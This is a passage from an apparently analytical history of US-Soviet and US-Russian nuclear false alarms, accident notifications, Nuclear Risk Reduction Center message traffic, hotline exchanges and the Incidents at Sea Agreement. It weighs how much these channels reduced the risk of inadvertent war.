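The next serious alarm came from a communications fault. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent circuit began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed what followed in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. At about 2:26 a.m., SAC's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later, more. SAC telephoned NORAD, where officers saw no launches. SAC's duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

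Within minutes, officers at all the command posts concluded that the data were false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow a pattern that an attack would produce, and displays at different posts showed different attacks. On 6 June, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false alarm recurred at 3:38 p.m. Bomber crews started their engines again. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, noted that officers had contained this alarm at a lower level than the first.

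Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected circuit to fail again. NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should check NORAD's data against the sensors before alerting the bombers.

Soviet officials again had to ask about the false alarms. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko brought them up with the American ambassador in Moscow, and on 16 June Dobrynin asked Secretary of State Edmund Muskie about them. Muskie answered that human judgment stood between a false signal and war. The Soviet questions suggest that Washington had not already sent an explanation.

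### Why checks were faster than messages

American officers dealt with possible attacks in three stages. A missile display conference linked the duty officers at the command posts, who compared the data. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officials such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Only a missile attack conference brought in the president, and Hart and Goldwater found that nobody had ever convened one. Since the president had to approve hotline messages, an alarm would normally have to pass two rounds of checking before anyone could ask Moscow about it.

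A lower threshold, requiring a report of every unexplained detection, would have meant roughly two messages a week from the United States to the Soviet Union about things like heat sources and falling debris. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 missile display conferences, about one every four days, on detections that might have threatened North America. Only four threats in that period went on to an assessment conference.

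One of the four conferences concerned a real object, the body of a rocket falling out of orbit. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon tracked it and reported a missile launch from a submarine nearby. Odom received the call at four in the morning and told Brzezinski that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". This incident fits the words "unidentified objects" better than the more famous computer faults do, but no one could have sent a message and received an answer in time.

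Even an attack from Soviet territory would have left little time. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, satellites detect a land-based missile within three minutes of launch, officers have three or four more minutes to judge the warning, and the president then has at most twelve to decide. Drennon estimated that a message of two or three sentences could go to Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval. Translating an official Soviet message had taken about ten minutes. A question and an ordinary answer would therefore take about fifteen minutes, plus the time Soviet officials needed to check what their own forces were doing.

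The codes saved some of this time, and a one-line denial would be quick to translate. But an attacker would also deny it, and the officers already had better evidence from their radars and satellites. Asking could also do harm, because Soviet leaders would learn from ATOM 222 that Washington suspected an attack and might be about to retaliate.

A notice could have been more useful just after the alarm, to explain military activity that the other side might see. In June 1980 reporters asked whether Soviet officers might react to the American alert and set off a "chain reaction". A Pentagon official could only say that he hoped the Soviet system had safeguards as good as his own. On 3 June the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had ruled out an attack. It stayed up for several hours, so Washington had ample time to explain the flight to Moscow.

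Advance notice of real launches would also have made the internal checks more reliable. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one appeared to be on a course that led to another threat assessment conference. If the faulty circuit had failed that day, the sensors would have confirmed that Soviet missiles were in flight. The 1971 agreement may have required notice of this launch, depending on the missiles' direction, but the 1988 agreement would have required it regardless.

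All these American alarms came outside a direct military confrontation. Karas (2001), in *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an accidental nuclear war is most likely to follow a false warning during an international crisis. Officers who expect an attack may give less weight to radar that shows no missiles. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 therefore show that checking worked in fairly calm conditions, but they provide little evidence of how well it would have worked in October 1962.

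### September 1983: Petrov's five missiles

The best-known Soviet alarm came at a worse time, less than four weeks after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated five missile launches from the United States. Gottemoeller and Zhukov recount that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert.

Petrov later said he took about five minutes to report the alert as false. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with so few missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. Ground radars then detected no missiles. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds registered on the satellites as the heat of rocket engines.

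Petrov is the main source for his own reasoning, and popular accounts that say he single-handedly prevented a war probably exaggerate. Other officers stood between him and the Soviet leadership, and they would also have sought radar confirmation. But Petrov's judgment kept the warning from reaching them as a probable attack at a time when they had reason to fear one.

The 1971 text is as ambiguous about this alarm as it is about the American computer faults. A query to Washington would have had to go through Yuri Andropov, the ailing Soviet leader, and an answer could hardly have arrived before the radars showed whether missiles were coming. Moscow could have explained the alarm afterward, but it very probably did not, since the incident remained secret until the 1990s. Brezhnev had told Carter in 1979 that such errors must never happen, so his successors had good reason to keep quiet when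 the Soviet system made one.

### October 1986: the fire aboard K-219

On 3 October 1986 an explosion in a missile tube started a fire aboard K-219, a Soviet submarine patrolling near Bermuda with more than a dozen nuclear-armed missiles. K-219 surfaced, and the crew fought the fire and shut down the reactors, but the submarine sank on 6 October.

This time Moscow disclosed the accident before being asked. Gorbachev informed Reagan within about a day, and TASS announced it publicly. According to the Soviet statement, specialists saw no danger of a nuclear explosion, an unauthorized launch or radioactive contamination.

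It is unclear whether Gorbachev's message was a notice under the 1971 agreement. If the specialists were right, Article 2 did not require one, since it covers only incidents with a possible nuclear detonation. One could argue that nobody could be sure of this while missiles were burning. Gorbachev may also have been acting under Article 5, which lets each side explain a nuclear incident when it sees fit. If the message cited the agreement or opened with the code ATOM 111 or ATOM 666, that would settle the question. The lack of a code would prove little, because the protocol lets the sender choose another form.

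Gorbachev also had strong reasons to write that were unrelated to the agreement. Foreign governments had condemned his slow disclosure of the Chernobyl disaster that April, and he was due to meet Reagan in Reykjavik on 11 October. The American navy was bound to notice a burning submarine on the surface near Bermuda. Silence would have hurt him badly and hidden very little, whereas Soviet leaders could have kept a false alarm inside a bunker secret with much less risk.

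The message was still useful. An unexplained explosion on a missile submarine within range of American cities could look like a botched launch. Gorbachev's account reached Reagan while the submarine was still afloat, and American officials could check it against what their own ships and aircraft saw.

### January 1995: a notice that went to the wrong ministry

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Norway's northern coast. Russian warning officers, who did not know about the launch, reported a possible missile. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert. For several minutes he and his commanders considered whether to activate the briefcases they could use to order a nuclear strike.

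Norway had no duties under the Soviet-American agreements, but it had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch weeks earlier. For reasons still unknown, the notice never reached the defense ministry. If Russian officers suspected an American submarine missile, the 1971 agreement arguably required Russia to notify Washington of the unidentified object on their screens. Gottemoeller and Zhukov's account includes no such message.

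They consider it "fair to assume" that the alarm would not have happened if Norway's notice had gone through the Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. That center was part of the defense ministry, so the notice would not have had to pass from one ministry to another, which is where it was lost.

That makes the center a better route, but the notice might not have prevented the alarm even if it had gone there. Someone at the center would still have had to pass it to the warning officers, and unless we know why the foreign ministry failed to do so, we cannot say whether the center would have. The notice also had to be specific enough to be useful weeks later. The rocket was larger and flew higher than those the Norwegians usually launched, so its radar track might still have puzzled an officer who had read about a research rocket. A second message a day before launch, like those the 1988 agreement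 requires, would have been a better remedy than only sending the original notice to the center.

There are also doubts about how close the danger was. Much of the drama comes from Yeltsin's announcement the next day that he had used his briefcase for the first time. He was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reason to want to look like a vigilant commander. The briefcase is a communications device, so switching it on does not launch anything. A lone rocket was an unlikely start to a war, although some officers feared that a single high-altitude explosion might blind their radars before a larger attack. The radars soon showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Unlike the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, this one reached the president while it was still under way, but that does not mean he was about to launch.

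### Counting the notices

| Event | What appeared | How it ended | Did the 1971 text require notice? | Was notice given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979, United States | A submarine missile off Oregon | Officers identified a falling rocket body | Arguably, until they identified it | Very unlikely |
| 9 November 1979, United States | 1,400 missiles | Sensors showed no launch; six to eight minutes | Arguably, during the alarm | Almost certainly not during the alarm; apparently none before Brezhnev complained |
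| 3 June 1980, United States | Changing numbers of missiles | Sensors showed no launch; minutes | Arguably, during the alarm | Almost certainly not during the alarm; Moscow asked later |
| 6 June 1980, United States | Land-based missiles | Officers recognized the same fault; minutes | Doubtful | Almost certainly not during the alarm; Moscow asked later |
| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | Five missiles | Petrov reported a false alarm; about five minutes | Arguably, during the alarm | Very unlikely |
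| 3 October 1986, Soviet Union | Explosion and fire on a missile submarine | The submarine sank after three days | Only if a nuclear detonation was possible | Yes, within about a day; legal basis open |
| 25 January 1995, Russia | One rocket | Radars showed it heading away; minutes | Not from Norway; arguably from Russia | Norway gave notice, which did not reach warning officers |

Neither government is known to have notified the other about any of the five false alarms from 1979 to 1983, but a prompt message followed the one weapons accident. The evidence that no notice was given is stronger for the American alarms than for Petrov's. Because hotline messages required presidential approval, it is nearly certain that none went out during the American alarms. American diplomats might have said something privately afterward, but the Soviet complaint and questions make this unlikely. For Petrov's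 alarm, the only evidence is that Moscow kept the incident secret.

The earlier illustrative calculation also applies to these cases. It assumed that a working agreement produces a notice in half of qualifying events and a purely political one in 5%. The four American silences probably reflect one habit, so they count as one case, and the Soviet silence counts as another. If both cases required notice, an observer who began with even odds would now put the chance that the agreement worked at about 22%. Also counting the K-219 message as a notice under the agreement would raise this to 73%. But Chernobyl and the coming summit gave Gorbachev other reasons to write. If they made a message 40% likely even under a purely political agreement, the chance that the agreement worked would be only about 26%.

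## What the notification channels carried

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow began formal work on 1 April 1988. The US State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012) dates the first American treaty notice to 6 April and the first Soviet one to 2 June, just after the INF Treaty took effect. By the end of the year the two centers had exchanged 1,800 treaty messages, almost all about the INF Treaty.

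Before June the centers had to carry only notices of certain missile launches under the agreements of 1971 and 1972. The Soviets may have been silent because they launched nothing that required notice, but their silence suggests that the centers had little to do under the older agreements. The centers became busy when the two countries began destroying missiles and inspecting each other's bases.

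### What the totals include

Later totals are much larger, but some include far more than messages exchanged with Moscow. By its tenth anniversary the American center had sent and received 15,000 notifications, according to a State Department official quoted by Gottemoeller and Zhukov. Those messages served nearly 20 agreements and reached more than 100 countries directly or indirectly. From 1991 the center also ran the American end of a network for the European security body now called the OSCE, and in 1997 it began sending notices to the inspectors who enforce the ban on chemical weapons.

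The centers in Washington and Moscow exchanged more than 25,000 New START notifications with each other between February 2011 and early 2023, or close to six a day.

Jody Daniel, the American center's director, gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov a breakdown of all its traffic from 2017 to 2022. These are the main entries for 2022:

| Subject of the messages | Received | Sent |
|---|---|---|
| Military activities in Europe (Vienna Document) | 1,561 | 36 |
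| Long-range nuclear forces (New START) | 891 | 1,182 |
| Tanks, artillery and other conventional forces in Europe | 844 | 55 |
| Chemical weapons ban | 77 | 122 |
| Missile and space launches (Hague Code of Conduct) | 66 | 114 |
| Two treaties on nuclear explosions | 8 | 8 |
| Service and miscellaneous | 10 | 2 |

About half of these roughly 5,000 messages concerned conventional forces in Europe, and about 40% concerned New START. Daniel's breakdown has no entry for the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement. If either government used the centers to report a nuclear accident or a false alarm in those six years, the message must be among the 76 that the center counted as service or miscellaneous, a category that includes routine maintenance. A government could also have used the hotline, which the 1971 agreement prefers for urgent messages. Accident notices therefore made up almost none of the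 centers' work, although the figures cannot rule out that one was sent.

Cyber incidents are a useful comparison because they are also unplanned and often embarrassing. The United States and Russia began exchanging cyber notices through the centers in 2013, and the American center shares similar notices with its OSCE partners. Daniel's figures contain only 26 cyber messages in six years, against almost 13,000 under New START. Serious cyber incidents were more common than that. Governments seem to use such a channel far more when a treaty tells them exactly what to report and by when than when they have to decide for themselves.

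### How a routine notice travels

A launch notice under the 1988 agreement gives the date and the launch and impact areas, with coordinates for each impact area if the missile carries several warheads. New START notices also covered bomber flights, inspections, and the production and destruction of weapons.

In Washington, another agency usually drafts the notice. The US State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* describes how the center handles outgoing and incoming notices. An officer checks the draft against a format that both countries have agreed on, other staff review it, and the center transmits it in English within the time the treaty allows. The Russians translate it. When a Russian notice arrives, an officer who reads Russian translates it and distributes it to the agencies concerned. If it is urgent, the officer telephones military and intelligence agencies, on a secure line when necessary,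 before sending the written version.

The fixed formats make translation faster, and a computer can do some of it. They also remove a political obstacle, since the notices are "in essence preauthorized", as Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe them, and no senior official has to approve each one. During the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, by contrast, a message to Moscow would have needed the president's approval.

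Preauthorization works for launch notices because officials know in advance what a notice will disclose, but nobody can agree beforehand to disclose an accident whose cause and consequences are unknown. The secret codes of 1976 had already supplied standard wording for accidents and alarms, but someone still had to decide to send each message.

Between notices, the operators test the line every two hours. TIME reported in December 2023 that the American center had two backup facilities and was linked to Russia by both satellite and undersea cable.

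### What the volume of traffic can show

Thousands of messages a year are good evidence that the equipment works and that both governments staff it with trained people. They are weaker evidence of speed because the totals don't include delivery times, though treaty deadlines do give each side a reason to complain about late notices.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *To the Point of Failure* (2022) argues more broadly that regular use of a channel builds trust and makes it familiar before a crisis. This is plausible for the operators, since an officer who has handled hundreds of Russian notices will recognize an odd one and know whom to call. But presidents and defense ministers, who would have to believe a message in a crisis, have no such practice because routine notices rarely reach them.

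The number of messages does not measure danger. The two sides exchanged 2,368 New START notices in 2019 and 1,704 in 2021, during the pandemic. The total then rose by 22% in 2022, but few people would say that nuclear war became less likely that year, when Russia invaded Ukraine and Russian leaders made veiled nuclear threats.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the notices of 2022 helped clear up possible misperceptions about the movement of nuclear forces. That may well be true, since a bomber flight is less puzzling to an officer who has been told about it. But they do not identify a case in which a notice eased one side's worry about a movement.

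Launch notices relate most directly to inadvertent war, because a test missile can look like the start of an attack. Alberque and colleagues know of no reported disruption in these notices since the 1988 agreement took effect. There is also no publicly known case since then of a properly announced American or Russian test causing serious alarm. The 1995 scare involved a Norwegian rocket whose notice went astray.

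This record is encouraging, but unannounced tests had not often caused serious alarms either. Even the Soviet submarine launch of March 1980 led only to a threat assessment conference. The notices have probably removed an occasional source of worry, but it is unknown how often that worry would have become dangerous.

An American decision in 2022 also suggests that governments doubt advance notice is enough when tension is high. After Vladimir Putin announced a "special duty regime" for Russia's nuclear forces at the start of the invasion of Ukraine, Washington postponed an intercontinental missile test. The 1988 agreement would have required it to tell Moscow about the test at least a day ahead. American officials evidently thought that even an announced launch might be misread or look like a threat.

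### The message of 11 September 2001

The centers rarely send ad hoc messages, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, and the best-documented case came about a decade after the Cold War.

On 11 September 2001, hijackers crashed an airliner into the Pentagon, and the military communication link between the Pentagon and Moscow went down. The United States was raising its forces to DEFCON 3, the alert level it had ordered in October 1973 without telling the Soviet Union. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, had the State Department's center write to its counterpart in the Russian Ministry of Defense. The message gave the new alert level and added, "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations."

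The US State Department later wrote, wrongly, that American forces had gone to their "highest alert level". They had gone to DEFCON 3, the middle of a five-step scale. The error makes the situation sound closer to nuclear war than it was.

The message gave a plain statement of the alert level and the reason for it, which Soviet leaders had lacked in 1973. It is unclear whether the hotline, a separate system, was still working, but because there was a second line in another building, Armitage could reach Moscow without first finding out.

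The message probably removed little danger, however, because people around the world were watching the attacks on television and relations with Russia were fairly good. Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President George W. Bush, and he offered help. Neither Gottemoeller and Zhukov nor TIME gives the hour the message was sent or mentions a Russian reply, so it is hard to say whether it reached anyone still wondering about the alert.

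The centers might not have changed what happened in 1973 either. Kissinger wanted Soviet leaders to notice that alert and take it as a warning, so he could not honestly have told them that it had nothing to do with them. In 2001 the American government had good reason to explain itself and no failure of its own nuclear forces to report. Its message is therefore weak evidence of whether a government would report a lost warhead or a faulty warning computer.

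### The Oreshnik notice of 2024

On 21 November 2024, Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It carried a conventional warhead but could carry a nuclear one. Putin called the strike a response to Ukraine's use of American and British missiles against Russian territory.

Both governments confirmed that Russia had told Washington beforehand. Semafor's *Russia informed US of ballistic missile attack on Ukraine, US official confirms* (2024) cites an American official. Sabrina Singh, the deputy Pentagon press secretary, then confirmed on the record that the notice came "briefly, before the launch, through nuclear risk reduction channels", according to the US Defense Department's *Russians Launch New Missile at Dnipro* (2024).

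Only Moscow gave an exact interval, which the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, put at 30 minutes in TASS's *Kremlin clarifies notification process for Oreshnik missile launch*. The transcript in Rev's *Pentagon Press Briefing for 11/21/24* (2024) shows that a reporter asked Singh how much warning there was. She said only "briefly", which is consistent with Peskov's figure but doesn't confirm it, and referred further questions to the State Department.

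The 1988 agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice, so 30 minutes would have been too late. Peskov said the agreement did not apply because the Oreshnik is an intermediate-range missile, not an intercontinental one. *Reimagining Risk Reduction* (Sokov, Shah and colleagues, 2025) lists the notice under the 1988 agreement, but the text better supports Peskov's reading because it covers only intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. Singh also called the Oreshnik an intermediate-range missile, although she said Russia had based it on an intercontinental model, the RS-26. The notice is therefore best understood as a voluntary message about a launch that fell just outside the agreement.

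Peskov gave two accounts of why Russia sent the notice. He first said that an automated system in constant contact with its American counterpart had sent it. Two days later, in TASS's *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says*, he called it "simply a responsible move". If no one decided to send it, Russia's leaders deserve little credit for restraint that day. More likely, officers used a standard format and someone with authority let them send it.

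#### Did it calm or threaten?

Six days after the strike, Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, called the notice a "stabilizing factor" in a very dangerous situation. He promised that Moscow would keep informing Washington of launches and hoped Washington would do the same. In the same remarks, he said the strike itself was a signal to the West to "stop" (Reuters, *Russia warns US against 'spiral of escalation'*, 2024). Peskov likewise called it a "warning bell" (TASS, *Strike with Oreshnik missile was a timely and effective response*). Starchak (2024) argues in *Russia's Hypersonic Missile Attack on Ukraine Was an Attempt at Blackmail* that the strike had limited military value and that the Kremlin's real aim was to intimidate Europeans.

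Moscow used the strike to make Western governments fear what Russia might do next, and the notice to keep American officers from mistaking the missile for the start of a nuclear attack. The notice made it safer for Russia to threaten those governments. A channel that makes threats safer may also make governments readier to issue them, but Russia would probably have fired this missile anyway, so in this case the notice was still better than silence.

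It is doubtful that the notice did much to calm anyone. American officials had briefed Ukraine and other allies in the days before the strike that Russia might use an experimental missile, so Washington was already expecting it. Satellites and radars would also have shown within minutes that a single missile was heading for Ukraine. The notice could still have told officers when to expect the launch. According to TASS, Singh said at her briefing on the day of the strike that the United States had seen no change in Russia's nuclear posture and had not changed its own. This would be expected whether or not the notice made a difference.

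Russia's launch notice extended the practice to a combat strike against a country that Washington was arming. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that day that he doubted the two governments had ever had an understanding about launch notices in a war between one of them and a third country.

### What continued after 2023

Russia suspended New START in February 2023 and said it would resume only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine's defense. Russia then stopped sending daily notices about its nuclear forces. The United States kept sending its own until June, hoping to bring Russia back.

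Notices of long-range missile launches continued. In November 2024, for example, the United States notified Russia before it tested a Minuteman III missile, according to Sokov and colleagues. American officials had told TIME in late 2023 that Russia's total notices would probably come to less than a tenth of the 2019 level. Based on the 854 notices Russia sent under New START in 2019, that would be at most about 85 a year. The operators also kept testing the line. In December 2024, Gamberini (2024), in *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)*, described the American center as still working around the clock.

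Contact between more senior officials was less reliable. Sokov and colleagues report that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Russian defense ministry refused for several months to answer calls from the Pentagon. The center in Moscow, which belongs to the same ministry, kept exchanging messages with Washington throughout.

The evidence is thinner for the period since New START expired on 5 February 2026, resting mainly on the absence of accusations that Alberque and colleagues noted in May. A government must give twelve months' notice to leave the 1988 agreement, so if neither government had given notice by then, the duty to notify should last until at least May 2027. But Russia stopped carrying out New START without formally withdrawing, and it could do the same with the 1988 agreement.

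On the day New START expired, the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko said the notices should continue, calling the exchange "essential" in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications*. They would have to continue without agreed limits on weapons, since an American official said that month that there was no "gentlemen's agreement" to keep observing the old ones, RFE/RL reported. Yet the two governments agreed on 5 February to restore a senior military dialogue that they had suspended in 2021, according to the Associated Press (2026). Because that dialogue was still suspended in 2023 and 2024, those years were the harder test of whether the notices could continue when relations were bad.

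Habit does not explain why launch notices passed that test. New START notices were far more routine, at about 2,000 a year, yet Russia stopped sending its share as soon as it saw something to gain. Russia has also used launch notices as leverage when it risked little by doing so. In 2008 it suspended those it sent under the Hague Code of Conduct, a looser arrangement among many countries, but it was still separately obliged to notify Washington. A government that stopped announcing its long-range tests to Washington would risk having one mistaken for an attack on the United States and drawing retaliation against its own country.

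## How the hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement compare

The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement were both used more than the accident notices agreed in 1971. Soviet and American leaders wrote to each other over the hotline in at least four crises, and naval officers from the two countries met regularly to argue over breaches of the agreement's rules. But frequent use does not by itself make war less likely, and leaders used the hotline to threaten as well as to reassure each other.

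### The hotline in the 1967 war

The two governments rarely used the hotline for almost four years after it opened in August 1963. The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*, a private website with declassified texts, reports that before June 1967 they used it once a year for New Year's greetings. The cable was also easily damaged. Thacher (1990), in *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers*, collected press reports that a Danish bulldozer operator and a Finnish farmer had each cut it by accident.

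War broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbors on 5 June 1967. That morning Premier Alexei Kosygin sent President Lyndon Johnson a hotline message asking him to use his influence with Israel. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, this was the first substantive message on the line, and by 10 June nineteen more had followed.

The operators' lack of practice showed in the first exchange. The Americans asked their Soviet counterparts how to address Kosygin and, following the reply, addressed Johnson's first message to "Comrade Kosygin". In recollections published by the State Department, Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, who was advising Johnson in Washington, said Dobrynin later told him that the Soviets had wondered whether the president was making fun of them.

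In their early messages, both leaders said they wanted a cease-fire and would work for one at the United Nations. Johnson asked for Soviet support on the morning of 6 June for a resolution that combined a cease-fire with a prompt withdrawal of forces (*Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*; Johnson, 1967). He also denied an Egyptian claim that American carrier aircraft had joined the attack, and wrote that he hoped Kosygin could correct Cairo, "since you know where our carriers are." Soviet ships had been following the carriers for days, so Kosygin could check the denial himself.

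The message took 22 minutes to reach Moscow, but Kosygin did not reply for about eight hours. Meanwhile the Soviet ambassador in New York accepted a cease-fire resolution that did not call for withdrawal. Johnson's advisers were surprised and delighted. That evening Johnson told Kosygin that the Security Council had adopted the text unanimously. Thompson said this message was meant to "nail down the cease-fire". Diplomats in New York had made the bargain, and the hotline helped Washington hold Moscow to it. Thompson thought Washington would probably have accepted withdrawal too, so Kosygin might have gotten the terms he wanted if he had replied sooner.

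#### The *Liberty* and the threat over Syria

On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty* off the Egyptian coast, and the Sixth Fleet sent aircraft to defend it. Soviet observers might have mistaken the aircraft for an American attack on Egypt. Johnson wrote to Kosygin that they were going only to investigate. Within an hour of receiving this, Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president. Thompson considered this the right use of the hotline and said that it greatly impressed the Russians.

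Documents in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, a copy of the official record, show, however, that the fleet's commander had authorized his pilots to destroy forces attacking the ship, so the word "investigation" understated their orders. The commander recalled them at 10:40 a.m. Washington time, 37 minutes before Johnson's message went out. By then the State Department had also telephoned the Soviet embassy with the same explanation. So the hotline message probably added the president's authority to a reassurance Moscow was already receiving.

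Two days later Kosygin used the line to threaten Johnson. Israel was advancing into Syria, a country Moscow supported. Kosygin wrote that unless the fighting stopped in the next few hours, the Soviet Union would act independently, possibly with military force, and that this might bring the two powers "into a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". Thompson checked the Russian text to make sure it contained the word "military".

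Moscow sent the threat at 8:48 a.m., Johnson received it at 9:05, and he sent his answer at 9:39, according to the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*. He wrote calmly that Washington had pressed Israel overnight and that Israel had promised to stop. But he also made a threat that was not in the letter by ordering the Sixth Fleet to turn toward the eastern Mediterranean. The CIA director, Richard Helms, recalled in Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record* that Soviet submarines would report the turn to Moscow immediately.

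Miller (2020) argues in *Nuclear Hotlines* that the hotline intensified the crisis at this moment. That puts too much blame on the hotline, because Moscow had other ways to deliver its threat. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations warned the Americans the same day that the fighting could lead to military measures. The hotline delivered the threat faster and directly to the president, but it also let him answer within the hour.

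The exchange may have helped end the fighting. Johnson had passed on an Israeli report that the firing had stopped, and Kosygin replied that Israeli forces were still attacking. That morning a senior American official told the Israeli ambassador that the report had better be true, or American credibility with the Russians would suffer. But Washington had been pressing Israel since the night before, and Miller notes that by then Israel had taken the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

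### Pressure in 1971 and 1979

In December 1971 Soviet-backed India was at war with American-backed Pakistan. On 12 December Nixon used the hotline to tell Brezhnev that time was "of the essence to avoid consequences neither of us want" (Nixon, 1971, *Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*). He proposed to continue talking through the usual confidential channels, so he did not need the hotline to reach Brezhnev and seems to have chosen it for emphasis. Kissinger, who drafted the message with Haig, wrote in his memoirs that they sent it "to keep up the pressure".

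Moscow's reply the next morning had little substance. The State Department's *Message From the Soviet Leadership to President Nixon* (1971) records Moscow saying that it was clarifying "all the circumstances in India" and would report back. Kissinger later credited American pressure, including a naval deployment, with persuading Moscow to restrain India, but Moscow conceded nothing in this reply.

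In the State Department's *Message From the Government of the United States* (1971), sent on 17 December, American officials told China that they had used the hotline to demand an urgent end to the fighting. China, like the United States, supported Pakistan, and Nixon was about to visit Beijing. By disclosing the message, Washington also used a channel built for private emergencies to send a political signal to a new partner.

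President Carter used the hotline to protest after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. UPI (1979) reported the next day that he had told Brezhnev to withdraw or face "very serious consequences". The quick report suggests that someone in Washington wanted Americans to know about the warning, though it may have been an ordinary leak. According to Miller, Carter described the message as the toughest he sent as president. In the CC CPSU Politburo's *Reply to an appeal of President Carter about the issue of Afghanistan* (1979), Brezhnev answered that he could not agree "in any way" with Carter's assessment. Soviet troops were already in Kabul by then and remained there.

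A hotline therefore lets leaders who want to coerce each other send threats faster and more clearly. This can be safer than leaving the other side to guess from troop movements, and it gives the recipient a way to answer. But the hotline does not make the sender more moderate or the recipient calmer. Brezhnev's letter of October 1973 contained much the same threat as Kosygin's message, and Nixon's advisers responded to it with a nuclear alert.

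We don't know how often the hotline calmed a crisis and how often leaders used it to pressure each other. Thacher wrote in 1990 that no exact statistics on its use had been released. Harsh messages are also more likely than dull ones to appear in newspapers and memoirs.

### How the naval rules worked

The Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with a more frequent danger than the hotline did. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other, and pilots flew threateningly close to the other side's vessels. The historian David Winkler, cited by the U.S. Naval Institute, traces these incidents to the growth of the Soviet navy after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970.

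The agreement builds on the international rules for preventing collisions, which already applied to both navies. It adds rules for close encounters between warships. Captains must not disrupt the other side's formations, shine lights on its ships' bridges or launch objects toward its ships. They must use recognized signals when maneuvering close together, and warn nearby ships when submarines are exercising. A paper published by the Japan Institute of International Affairs mentions a special set of flag signals that let one crew tell the other what its ship was doing. A captain could use them without consulting Washington or Moscow.

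Complaints go through the naval attachés, the officers who represent each navy in the other's capital. Delegations then discuss the complaints at the yearly review. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the first meeting of the agreement's consultative committee led to a protocol in May 1973 in which each side promised not to make simulated attacks on the other's nonmilitary ships.

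The review faced a hard test in 1980. In April, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the American landing ship *Harlan County* was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that the United States alleged six Soviet violations in eight days and protested to the Soviet attaché. Two more incidents followed that month. The review was due in Moscow on 12 May. The Office of the Secretary of Defense had already considered delaying it or moving it to a neutral city, and now the head of the US Navy considered postponing it too.

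A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against postponing the review because doing so might let Moscow claim that Washington had breached the agreement, and because the review was the proper place to seek redress. His view prevailed. The Americans went to Moscow and discussed the *Harlan County*, but they declined the lavish outings of earlier years. Their hosts were offended and kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. When Soviet officers visited in 1981, the Americans took them to a home and garden store in Virginia, whereas the 1979 visit had included tours of New York and Newport.

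### Did the rules reduce dangerous incidents?

John Lehman, the Secretary of the Navy, thought the Incidents at Sea Agreement worked. In 1983 he said that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". The Americans had in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 he said the number of incidents was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones judged the agreement similarly favorably that year in his *International Security* article "A Quiet Success for Arms Control".

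Lehman's judgment deserves some weight because he was building up the American fleet to fight the Soviet one and had little reason to flatter the Soviets. But "way down" is imprecise, and a reliable comparison would need yearly counts from before and after 1972 that used the same definition of a dangerous incident, ideally from both navies. The *Harlan County* figures are only American allegations, but they show how much one deployment can change a total, since that ship alone accounted for eight alleged incidents in sixteen days.

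Signing the agreement may have changed how many incidents were reported. Once officers knew that their reports would feed into a yearly review, they had a reason to record more breaches, though they might also have overlooked small ones to keep relations smooth. The late 1960s were probably an unusually bad period, which is why Washington asked for talks, so some improvement was likely even without an agreement.

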